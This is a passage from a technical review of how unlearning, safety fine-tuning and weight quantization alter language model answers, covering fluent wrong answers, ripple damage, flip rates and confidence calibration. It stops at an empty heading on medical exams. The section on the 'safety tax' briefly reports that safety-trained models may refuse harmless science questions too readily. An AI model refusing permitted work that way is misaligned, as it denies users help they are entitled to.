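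RMU lowers scores on standard tests only slightly. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall of 1.1 points on the MMLU exam, from 58.5% to 57.4%. But the second term of RMU's loss protects only the kinds of text the retain set contains. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, makes the same point about the retain set's coverage.

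### Newer methods

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU now serve mainly as baselines for newer methods. Xu and colleagues describe SimNPO, a variant of NPO that beat RMU on a combined score for forgetting, privacy and usefulness. RMU suppressed the unwanted material more strongly than SimNPO but lost more general ability. ReGLU restricts training to a small set of directions, chosen to avoid those used for the retain set. It cut average accuracy on hazardous biology and cyber security questions to 35.1%, versus 38.1% for a competing method, and kept at least 95% of the original MMLU score. PISCES edits only the internal features it identifies with the unwanted concept, so its success depends on finding all of them.

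Later papers modify RMU. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes scrambling activations more selectively. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces RMU's random direction with one associated with truthfulness. The resulting models still unlearned the targeted knowledge, and they scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Developers can also use unlearning against false beliefs, as *LLM Ghostbusters* does with invented software packages.

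### Answers about erased knowledge

A model asked about something it was trained to forget may still recall it, decline to answer, produce nonsense or invent an answer. The outcome can depend on the choice of forget set alone. *Confess What You Know* (2026) asked several unlearned models the same question about a fictitious author. Models trained on two forget sets written without input from the model still gave the true answer. A model trained on a third set, built from information about the author drawn from the model itself, expressed uncertainty. When the researchers left out one component of that third procedure, the model made up a different attribute.

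Developers would usually prefer an admission of ignorance, and the obvious way to get one is to train the model to answer "I don't know". Gu and colleagues found that this can be a mask. A model trained that way often declined open questions about hazardous biology but kept high accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same material. They also asked each declined question a second time:

| Model | Declined once | Declined both times |
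|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

ReVa, the paper's own method, collects 20 prompts that the unlearned model already declines, extracts the direction of the model's activations on them, and trains forget-set activations toward that direction instead of a random one. Training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for "I don't know" training. BLUR is another method that scrambles activations. Even the best combination left more than a third of the questions without a refusal.

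A model can also seem to express uncertainty because of a test's format. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as option E on a multiple-choice test, models unlearned with gradient ascent and related methods chose it often, but they chose E about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". One model, trained with NPO, had learned to avoid options A to D. Once the researchers shuffled the options, it chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

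### Unlearning without invented answers

Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, tried to remove facts without causing the model to make up replacements. Their method, attention shifting, changes how much weight the model gives each earlier word. On forget-set text, it trains the model to pay less attention to words that carry facts, such as names and professions, and more to filler words. On retained text, it strengthens attention to the important words.

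They compared it with four baselines: gradient ascent, NPO, IHL (which penalises the unwanted token and promotes a likely alternative) and ULD (which subtracts the scores of a small helper model trained on the unwanted facts). The main test used a Llama-2-7B model that had learned the biographies of fictitious authors. The researchers asked the altered versions where one of them, Evelyn Desmet, was born:

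| Model | Answer |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels, Belgium." |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | "Des nobody, a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth" |
| NPO with retain term | "everybody." |
| ULD | "Evelyn Desmet was born in London, England." |
| Attention shifting | "Nobody knows." |

Only ULD's answer would likely mislead a user, because it has the same form as the true answer and shows no sign of doubt. IHL gave a garbled sentence that still revealed that the author was Belgian.

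GPT-4 judged that 0% of the attention-shifting model's responses contained invented answers and 0% contained the erased facts. When the researchers reworded the questions or added noise, 5% to 7% of answers were invented. IHL and ULD had higher rates of both invented answers and erased facts. Attention shifting also preserved other knowledge well. Accuracy was 76% on the remaining fictitious authors, up from 70% before unlearning, and 80% on general knowledge, down from 83%. With ULD, the figures were 56% and 50%.

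The zero for invented answers does not rule out garbled ones, because the judge counted an answer as invented only if it was coherent and false. At least one of the method's sample answers was garbled. "Nobody knows" is also a poor admission of ignorance, because a model that said it about a real person would be falsely claiming that no one else knows the answer either.

In Tan and colleagues' tuning experiments, partial unlearning produced plausible falsehoods most often, because it weakened the fact but left the model's fluency intact. A developer who chose a mild setting to be safe would therefore have made the problem worse. When they removed 20% to 60% of the attention to factual words, about 60% of answers about the erased authors were invented. The rate was still 48% at 80% removal and reached zero only at 99%. Varying the number of words suppressed had a similar effect. Targeting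 the most important 20% of words led to 65% invented answers, targeting 40% led to 26%, and targeting 60% led to none. Targeting 80% brought no further benefit and more than doubled the loss of retained ability.

### Damage to nearby knowledge

Developers can partly anticipate that a model will invent answers about erased facts, because they chose which facts to erase. Damage to its other answers is harder to anticipate. Ko and colleagues looked for this damage by having a language model write harmless questions using keywords from the forget set. A second model graded the unlearned model's answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant incomplete text or gibberish.

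| Method | Average before | Average after | Share graded 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 | 4.5 | 46% |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 7.3 | 2.3 | 75% |
| LLMU (gradient ascent plus random answers) | 7.3 | 3.5 | 39% |
| NPO with retain term | 7.3 | 3.7 | 32% |

The RMU model, which had lost one point on MMLU, could not give a coherent answer to a general question about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

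Most of this damage would be visible to a user, but the methods differ. If 46% of the RMU answers scored 1 and the overall average was 4.5, the remaining answers averaged about 7.4, close to the original 7.3. The RMU model tended either to collapse or to answer almost normally. The same calculation for NPO gives an average of only 4.9 for the answers that did not score 1. Some of these middling answers could be fluent but wrong, although a low grade can also mean that an answer is vague or off the subject.

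Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for questions that the unlearned models would fail, and up to 98.7% of the questions it found drew a grade of 1. That figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would meet such failures, because the search kept only questions that had already produced the worst answers. The search also rewarded gibberish more than plausible mistakes, so it was poorly suited to finding the latter.

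Retraining an unlearned model on the questions it had failed restored many answers but also brought back harmful content. This content appeared in 10% or 90% of responses, depending on the method. Adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again avoided the harmful content, but the search soon found more questions the model failed.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an erased fact can be reconstructed from related facts that the model still knows. The researchers chose 200 facts that each model knew and, after unlearning, asked the model about related facts, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options. They kept the related facts that the model affirmed with reasonable confidence, and a stronger model judged, on a scale from 0 to 5, how surely the erased fact followed from them. For most methods, measured forgetting was at least 20%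 lower than when the erased fact was tested alone. One model no longer confidently affirmed that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but the judge could infer it from two facts that the model still affirmed.

In that example, the damage showed in the token probabilities, but a user would still have seen the answer "Yes" for both supporting facts. Wei and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability. Entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.51 for one fact and from 0.11 to 0.44 for the other. If only two options had any weight, the probability of "Yes" would have dropped from about 98% to 89% for the first fact and from about 99% to 91% for the second.

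The study also measured how often answers about unrelated neighbouring facts stayed the same. On Llama-3-8B, unlearning in a question-and-answer format gave these results:

| Method | Neighbouring answers unchanged | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 63.3% |
| NPO | 95.7% | 63.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.2% | 63.3% |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent plus retain training) | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| SCRUB (imitates the unaltered model on the retain set) | 14.5% | 63.8% |

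A developer who checked only MMLU would have seen no damage in any of these models. Some of the change may come from the model learning to stop saying "Yes" rather than from lost knowledge, because this format trains it away from that answer and the neighbouring questions had the same format. When the researchers presented the unwanted facts as ordinary sentences, gradient ascent left 95% of neighbouring answers unchanged but removed much less of the unwanted knowledge.

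### How far the damage spreads, and whether anyone can predict it

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the effects of unlearning spread beyond the forget set. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They then unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of unwanted tokens. After each run, they measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages about the same subject, and on passages about different subjects.

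In every combination of model and method, average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on other text about the same subject, and smallest, but still present, on other subjects. Gradient ascent on Llama raised perplexity 5.2-fold, 3.8-fold and 2.4-fold, respectively. On the forget set, gradient ascent on Qwen raised it 12.9-fold, whereas NPO and UNDIAL raised it by only 5% to 65%. Those two methods appear to do little damage elsewhere partly because they had so little effect on the forget set itself.

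Higher perplexity need not mean wrong answers, so Su and colleagues gave the Llama models unlearned by gradient ascent a multiple-choice test on the same passages:

| Questions about | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 points |
| The same subject | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 points |
| Other subjects | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 points |

For every ten points of intended loss, the models lost about three points on unrelated subjects. The unintended damage was almost as large in other subjects as in the target's own, so a developer who tests only the target's subject would miss the damage elsewhere. These runs used no retain term, and a good one might have limited how far the damage spread. The absolute losses are much smaller than they appear from the perplexity figures.

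The second half of the study tries to forecast the damage before anyone runs the unlearning. The quantity to predict is

ρ = log(rise in perplexity on the other text) ÷ log(rise in perplexity on the forget set)

ρ is 0 if the other text is unaffected and 1 if it is degraded as much as the target. With the Llama averages above, ρ is about 0.8 for the same subject and 0.5 for other subjects.

The predictor uses 80 measurements of the two sets of text, such as their length, variety of vocabulary and distance apart in a standard embedding space. It doesn't use the unlearned model. Distance was the most useful measurement, and damage was greater when the sets were closer together. Damage also tended to be greater for long documents and for forget sets with many similar passages.

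The best predictor for each case explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in ρ on a subject left out of its training. UNDIAL's ρ was the easiest to predict. The type of predictor sometimes made a large difference. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the best explained 75% of the variation and the worst 26%.

For choosing among forget sets, the ranking matters more than the exact value, but the reported rank correlations conflict. Su and colleagues report correlations (where 1 is a perfect ordering) of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both models, but their control experiment on Llama, with the same kind of cross-validation, gives 0.54 and 0.59 for the full predictor. The audit would be a good way to rank risky runs if the higher figures hold, but only a rough guide if the lower ones do. In the control experiment, using only the distance and similarity between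 the centres of the two sets worked as well as using all 80 measurements for UNDIAL, but noticeably worse for the other methods.

The audit takes little compute only after its predictor has been trained on finished unlearning runs from the same model and method, with 90 forget sets in each case. Building a predictor would not help a developer planning a single removal, but it might help a company that handles deletion requests every week. Su and colleagues did not test RMU, and they say that correctness or calibration can change even when perplexity stays stable.

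### An illustration from medicine

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget how to make anthrax spores spread more easily. The forget set is 50 technical articles on this, and the retain set is encyclopedia articles on history, geography and sport. Later, a doctor asks the altered model how long a patient who has inhaled spores should take antibiotics.

The question is harmless, but it shares the name of the bacterium, the word "spores" and the idea of inhalation with the forget set, and nothing in the retain set resembles it. If perplexity rises fourfold on the forget set, twofold on texts about treating infections and by 10% on texts about heart disease, then ρ is log 2 ÷ log 4 = 0.5 for infections and log 1.1 ÷ log 4 = 0.07 for heart disease. If an audit predicted those values, the developer should test infectious disease first and add treatment guidelines to the retain set.

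Without that warning, mild damage can be worse for the patient than severe damage. Suppose the right answer is 60 days, and the unaltered model gave it a probability of 80% and gave "10 days" 15%. If unlearning changes these to 30% and 65%, the model will usually recommend 10 days, as plainly as it used to recommend 60. If unlearning goes much further, the model outputs repeated words, and the doctor looks the answer up.

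### The cost of safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning trains a model on examples of safe behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request. It can reduce ability even though it doesn't aim to erase knowledge. Researchers studying reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, call this loss a "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance holds or improves.

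*Safety Tax* (2025) measured how safety training affected the reasoning accuracy of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model. Training on the SafeChain dataset reduced average accuracy by 7.09%. Training on DirectRefusal, which teaches the model to refuse outright, reduced it by 30.91% but made the model safer than SafeChain did. On two other models, DirectRefusal lowered scores on a test of graduate-level science questions by about 15 points.

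*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as inevitable. The large gap between the two datasets is evidence against that, as is a later experiment. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) hypothesized that safety examples harm reasoning because people or other models wrote them in a style foreign to the model being trained. The researchers rewrote the examples to match the model's own style. Compared with ordinary training on the same datasets, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for another dataset, R1-ACT, while maintaining safety. The further the examples were from the model's own style, the more reasoning suffered. Much of the tax therefore seems to come from the training examples rather than from safety itself.

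These losses of accuracy don't show how the wrong answers looked. A model may score lower because it has learned to refuse too readily and declines harmless science questions, which misleads nobody. It may also score lower because it has learned to cut its reasoning short and gives wrong answers with no sign of doubt. A study would have to count refusals and errors separately to tell these cases apart.

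### Leaving the knowledge out

The main alternative to unlearning is to filter unwanted material out of the data before training. A filtered model has nothing to suppress, so no later training step distorts its probabilities or activations. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that unlearning should mean making a model nearly indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set. By that standard, lowering an answer's probability, scrambling activations and teaching refusals don't count as unlearning. They add that light retraining, or even quantization, can bring back supposedly forgotten knowledge.

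To filter training data, the developer must know what to exclude before an expensive training run, and filtering can't fix a model that already exists. How much ability the model loses depends on how much harmless text the filter removes along with the harmful text. A filter that discards every article mentioning anthrax would also remove the treatment guidelines, leaving the doctor in the invented case no better off.

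A filtered model may also guess when someone asks about the missing subject, for the reasons Kalai and colleagues give.

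## Experiments on quantization

Steering and unlearning change a model in a direction the developer chose, whereas quantization rounds the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). The rounding errors can affect answers on any subject, so most of the evidence concerns answers that change without an obvious pattern, and whether the model's confidence can be used to detect those changes.

### Rounding to a grid

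Suppose the weights in one part of a model lie between −1 and 1. A symmetric 4-bit grid covers that range with 15 levels, spaced 1/7 apart. A weight of 0.45 falls between 3/7 (0.429) and 4/7 (0.571) and rounds to the nearer one, 0.429. No weight moves by more than half a step, which is 0.071.

| Precision | Levels | Step | 0.45 becomes | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 255 | 1/127 | 0.449 | 0.004 |
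| 4 bits | 15 | 1/7 | 0.429 | 0.071 |
| 3 bits | 7 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 2 bits | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Weights vary in size across a model, so most methods give each small group of weights, often 128, its own grid. One unusually large weight can still make the grid too coarse for the rest of its group. If the largest weight in a group is 4, the 4-bit steps widen to 4/7, and 0.45 is rounded to 0.571. Some methods also round the activations while the model runs, which saves more computation but adds a second source of error.

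Quantization can also partly undo unlearning, because a small change to a weight disappears when the old and new values round to the same level. It can weaken safety training too. *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to repair that.

### How GPTQ and AWQ limit the damage

The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest level. Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, first run sample text through the model to find which errors matter most.

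GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one at a time, adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for the rounding error. Suppose two weights of 0.48 multiply the same input, so that only their sum, 0.96, affects the output. Plain rounding turns both into 0.429, for a sum of 0.857. GPTQ would round the first to 0.429, add the missing 0.051 to the second, and round the resulting 0.531 up to 0.571. The sum is then 1.0, which reduces the error from 0.103 to 0.04, even though the second weight is further from its original value.

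AWQ protects the weights that multiply large activations, because errors in those weights do the most harm. For example, it might double a weight of 0.48 to 0.96 before rounding and halve the matching activation. The doubled weight rounds to 1.0, which is equivalent to 0.5 at the original scale, so the error is 0.02, compared with 0.051 without the doubling.

GPTQ and AWQ both depend on a sample of text called calibration data, which is unrelated to the calibration of confidence. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026; not the Singh who worked with Sajjad) compared the two methods at 4 bits in eight combinations of model and test, each with five samples drawn from the same source. In five of the eight combinations, changing only the sample could reverse which method scored higher. A small published lead of one method over the other is therefore weak evidence for choosing it.

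### Flip rates beside the change in accuracy

The study that introduced flips as a measure of compression damage is by Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They quantized five chat models in several ways and compared each copy with the 16-bit original. On the MMLU exam, they found the following changes in accuracy (in points) and flips (as a share of all questions):

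| Model | GPTQ, 8-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | bitsandbytes, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +0.1, 0.6% | −0.6, 8.3% | −0.6, 7.5% | −1.5, 10.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | +0.1, 0.4% | −0.1, 6.5% | −0.2, 6.4% | −1.3, 8.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.0, 0.3% | −0.5, 4.3% | −0.8, 4.1% | −0.8, 5.7% |
| Yi-6B | +0.2, 1.4% | −1.5, 9.4% | −1.0, 7.7% | −2.1, 10.9% |
| Yi-34B | 0.0, 1.1% | −1.7, 7.1% | −0.7, 4.5% | −1.6, 7.4% |

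Almost nothing changed with 8-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, accuracy fell by at most 2.1 points, but between 4% and 11% of answers flipped. Within each family, larger models had fewer flipped answers.

Only flips from right to wrong can mislead someone who would have received a correct answer from the original model. Their share is half the sum of the two figures in each cell, the accuracy loss and the flip rate. For Llama-2-7B quantized with AWQ, about 4 in 100 answers flipped from right to wrong, while the exam score fell by only 0.6 points.

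Nearly as many answers improve as get worse, even though a four-option question has three wrong options. Dutta and colleagues traced this to the model being less certain of its wrong answers, which small errors therefore change more easily. When Llama-2-70B was right, the probability of its chosen option exceeded the runner-up's by 76 points on average, compared with 43 points when it was wrong. Under AWQ, 3.8% of its right answers changed, compared with 9.5% of its wrong ones. Because 63% of its answers were originally right, 2.4% of all questions went from right to wrong. Another 3.5% went from a wrong answer to a different one, which was right in nearly half of those cases.

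This is mildly reassuring for an engineer who can see token probabilities, because the answers most likely to flip are those that had the lowest confidence in the original model.

Longer answers tend to flip more often. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics in which models write out their working, an 8-bit copy of Llama-2-70B scored 0.3 points lower than the original but flipped on 14% of questions, and a 4-bit copy scored 2.1 points lower and flipped on 18%. In a written solution, the model often chooses between words that are almost equally likely, and a different choice early on can change everything after it.

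### What the changed answers look like

Dutta and colleagues also read longer answers by Llama-2-70B. One prompt was to explain, using physics, what happens to a satellite's orbital radius and period if its speed decreases. The original model's answer was that both increase, which matches the formula for circular orbits. The 8-bit copy's answer was that the radius decreases and the period increases. The 4-bit copy's answer was that the radius decreases and the period stays constant, with a citation of Kepler's second law. Both copies' answers presented the reasoning in orderly steps and contained no expressions of doubt.

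The example illustrates a fluent wrong answer well, but the original also contained a physics error. It reached the right conclusion from the false premise that the satellite's potential energy stays constant while its altitude rises. A student would have trouble telling from the prose which of the three to believe.

The researchers found similar problems in about 30 answers from a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and published ten of those answers. They describe this reading as subjective. GPT-4, acting as judge, also gave the compressed copies of this model lower scores, between 6.8 and 7.2 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the original. Some compressed copies of the 13-billion-parameter model scored higher than the original, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading.

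### Flips across the public record

Five chat models are a narrow base. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from published test results, each pairing a compressed model with its original on one test. Across all of them, the median flip rate was 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy. The two sources of data differ a good deal:

| Source | Comparisons | Median change in accuracy | Median flips |
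|---|---|---|---|
| Community-made copies of 2023-era models | 1,398 | 2.6 points | 13.7% |
| Newer copies from one vendor | 309 | 0.9 points | 4.8% |

The newer copies are far better, though part of the gap may come from size, since the vendor's models had 8 to 405 billion parameters and many of the older ones were small. Better methods have reduced the damage, but the change in accuracy still understates it about as much as before, since the ratio of flips to change in accuracy was 5.2 in both groups.

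In 145 comparisons, the compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, but in 128 of those some answers had still flipped. The most extreme case was a set of 198 exam questions, where 17% of answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. With so few questions, an exact tie can easily happen by chance.

Many of these tests were too small to show that compression did no harm. Among the vendor's copies, 17% of comparisons showed that accuracy had stayed within 2 points of the original, and 6% showed a detectable difference. The rest were inconclusive. The collections contain only what people chose to publish, so their medians don't describe quantized models in general.

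Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, report a much higher flip rate, 31.8%, for a 6-bit copy of Mistral-7B on school science questions. That figure isn't comparable with the others because it includes questions that both the original and the copy got wrong. They calculated it by subtracting from 100% the share of questions that both got right. Their accuracy figures imply that 12.6% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, a flip rate of 15.4%.

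Even 15.4% may be too high. Mistral's accuracy dropped from 80.8% to 71.0% at 8 bits, then barely changed between 8 and 4 bits, although rounding errors are many times larger at 4 bits. Vicuna-7B gained 10 points at 8 bits. Dutta and colleagues saw at most 1.4% of answers flip with 8-bit GPTQ weights on each of seven tests. A likelier explanation for the 8-bit changes in Mistral and Vicuna is that Rababah and colleagues scored the original models differently from the compressed copies. Singh raised one unaltered model's GSM8K score from 23% to 57% just by changing the rule that picks the final answer out of the text. Comparisons among the compressed copies are safer because they don't depend on the original's score.

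### Changes from one word to the next

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted changes in single tokens instead of whole answers. The study ran 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, over the same text as their originals. At each position, it checked whether both versions had the same most probable next token. The share of positions where they differed closely followed a quantity called total variation:

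total variation = ½ × sum over all tokens of |new probability − old probability|

Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the quantized copy gives them 45%, 46% and 9%. The changes are 5, 6 and 1 points, so the total variation, which is half their sum, is 6%. The preferred token has also changed, from the first to the second. When the total variation averaged 6% over a whole text, roughly 6% of the preferred tokens changed.

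Developers more often publish another measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance, so a method that halves the divergence reduces the number of changed tokens by only about 29%, not by half.

The typical 4-bit copy made by plain rounding had a KL divergence of 0.108. By Felicio's conversion, this corresponds to changing between 4% and 19% of preferred tokens, depending on the model and the text. At 2 bits, plain rounding changed 94% to 100% of preferred tokens.

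Many changed tokens are harmless, such as "big" for "large", so the number of changed tokens is a poor guide to how much ability a model has lost. Felicio compared two copies of Gemma-3-4B whose weights had been deleted in different ways. Nearly the same share of tokens had changed in both copies, but one lost 33 points on GSM8K and the other gained 5.

### How heavy is heavy?

Most evidence suggests that quantizing a model to 8 bits causes very small losses. Rababah and colleagues report that Kurtic and colleagues tested the Llama 3.1 models and found one 8-bit format effectively lossless, another nearly so, and 4-bit weights better than expected. But an 8-bit model can still differ noticeably from the original, especially when the method also rounds activations. Dutta and colleagues found that SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations, flipped 13.6% of Llama-2-7B's exam answers.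 Singh and Sajjad found that an 8-bit copy of the small model Phi-2 lost 17% in accuracy at judging whether film reviews were favourable.

At 4 bits, the choice of quantization method matters more. Fan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for images and text. Its average score on five tests was 74.5% before quantization. Plain rounding of the weights to 4 bits lowered it to 71.6%, while the best method kept it at 74.4%. When they also rounded activations to 8 bits, the score fell to 67.4% with plain rounding and to 69.9% with the best method. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, lost less than a point under the best method, even with rounded activations.

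Below 4 bits, small models suffer first. Rababah and colleagues measured accuracy on the science questions and perplexity on encyclopedia text (lower is better):

| Precision | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy | Perplexity | Mistral-7B: accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 62.8% | 10.2 | 71.0% | 7.0 |
| 4 bits | 62.0% | 10.5 | 71.2% | 7.1 |
| 3 bits | 60.4% | 11.4 | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 2 bits | 54.2% | 17.0 | 68.2% | 8.4 |

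These copies used a scheme designed for low precision. Other methods perform very poorly at 2 bits. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one of them raised the perplexity of LLaMA-7B from 5.7 to 468 and that of LLaMA-30B from 4.1 to 33. A model with a perplexity of 468 would probably write obvious nonsense that few people would trust. The 2-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B is a more plausible source of hidden errors, because it lost nearly 9 points of accuracy while its ability to predict ordinary text declined far less.

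It seems fair to call quantization a heavy intervention at 2 bits for any of these models, at 3 bits for small ones, and at 4 bits when the method also rounds activations. A good 4-bit copy of a large model is a light intervention by this standard, although some of its answers still flip.

### Does confidence fall with accuracy?

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, quantized four families of models to 4 bits with GPTQ and tested them on six sets of commonsense and science questions. Calibration error mostly rose, though it fell in some cases. The clearest increase was about a tenth, for LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage. The probabilities on that test were:

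| Model | True answer, before | After | Wrong answers chosen, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 46.2% | 45.2% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| OPT | 50.4% | 49.8% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Mistral | 61.1% | 59.7% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA | 56.8% | 53.7% | 95.3% | 95.1% |

Quantization somewhat lowered the probability of the correct answer in every model, mostly on questions where the original model already had low confidence. But when the quantized models chose a wrong answer, their confidence in it was about the same as before. The last two columns are more relevant to whether confidence reveals the damage, and the results there are discouraging.

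Most of the overconfidence was present before quantization, when BLOOM answered 46% of these questions correctly with an average confidence of 96%. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because the confidence in a whole sentence depends on the product of its token probabilities. If each token in one 20-token ending is 1.2 times as probable as the corresponding token in the other, the whole ending is about 38 times as probable, which gives 97% confidence.

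Singh and Sajjad avoided this problem by asking for one-word answers. They found that average confidence changed little under quantization, though it was slightly lower in most 4-bit copies. Higher confidence didn't reliably go with higher accuracy. The large confidence drops they name are all in 4-bit copies, and they mention none for the 8-bit Phi-2 that lost 17% on film reviews. If its confidence held steady, this would be a clear case of a model getting worse without its confidence falling.

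The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they emphasise different measures. Proskurina and colleagues emphasise the probability of the true answer, while Singh and Sajjad averaged the probability of whichever answer the model chose. By that second measure, Proskurina and colleagues' figures also barely changed, staying at 96.3% for BLOOM and falling from 96.8% to 96.5% for LLaMA. Felicio's results suggest that the average barely changes because individual changes largely cancel out. Where the two leading tokens were close, compression narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it.

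All of these figures are token probabilities. Stated confidence may behave differently, but there is less evidence on it. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models, when asked for a confidence score, mostly gave one between 80 and 100. If scores cluster like this, a decline in confidence would be hard to detect.

### Confidence that depends on the subject

*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* tests whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones equally well in every subject. A 16-bit and a 5-bit version of Llama-3-8B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions, and the results were scored in two ways.

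The simpler score, AUROC2, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The other, the M-ratio, is

M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

Here d′ measures how well the model answers the questions, and meta-d′ is the level of performance that would ideally produce the observed link between confidence and correctness. A ratio below 1 means that the model's confidence carries less information about correctness than expected from its performance.

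| Subject | M-ratio, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit | AUROC2, 16-bit | AUROC2, 5-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 1.54 | 0.61 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| History | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.672 | 0.669 |
| Geography | 0.80 | 1.21 | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| Science | 1.44 | 1.35 | 0.643 | 0.619 |

Quantization changed the ranking of subjects by M-ratio, moving arts from first place to last, but left the ranking by AUROC2 unchanged. The claim that quantization changes where confidence can be relied on therefore holds for only one measure. M-ratio is also the less reliable of the two, because it divides by d′, which was small and shifted unevenly between the versions. Confidence in arts answers even separated right from wrong slightly better at 5 bits.

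After quantization, a confidence threshold that still works in one subject may fail in another. Suppose a publisher tests the 16-bit model on history, finds that answers below a certain confidence are often wrong, and sends those answers to an editor. It then switches to the 5-bit copy and repeats the history test, where AUROC2 has hardly changed. If the publisher also uses the copy for geography, where AUROC2 fell from 0.668 to 0.629, more wrong answers may get past the threshold. With only 581 geography questions, that fall could be chance, but a history test can't show whether it is. The publisher therefore needs to check the threshold in each subject where it relies on it.

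### Repairing calibration

*Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how weight quantization affects calibration and how to improve it. Calibration can be restored after quantization if the confidence errors are systematic, for example if the model is overconfident by a similar amount throughout.

A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities:

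probability of option i = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ sum over options of e^(zⱼ/T)

*Towards Uncertainty-Aware Low-Bit Quantized LLMs for On-Device Inference* applies this to low-precision models by limiting the answer to one token from a short list, such as "yes" and "no". The developer picks the T that best matches confidence to accuracy on questions with known answers. In the earlier example, a damaged model gives every answer 90% confidence but gets only 78% right. If the questions are yes-or-no, a T of about 1.74 removes the calibration error by lowering the confidence to 78%.

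The model is still wrong on 22% of the questions, because dividing all the scores by the same number never changes which one is highest. With two options, it also preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, so it doesn't help an editor pick out the bad ones. A single T can't correct confidence that is too high in geography and too low in arts. The correction applies to token probabilities, so users see no difference unless the software displays the corrected figure.

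Reducing the errors themselves takes more work. Developers can train a model with the rounding already in place, so that it learns weights that still work when rounded. Felicio found that quantizing Gemma 3 models trained this way changed 23% to 45% fewer tokens than ordinary quantization at the same precision.

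## Tests in medicine, law and programming

Hospitals that keep patient records on site can run a compressed model without expensive hardware. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits, fits on one consumer graphics card, as Twagirayezu and Mitra note in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026). Most of the comparisons below are therefore between a quantized model and its original on medical questions. This section also covers medical tests of steering and unlearning, and one study that uses unlearning to improve programming models. The legal evidence covers only the errors of ordinary tools, with no altered version for comparison.

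### Compressed models on medical exams

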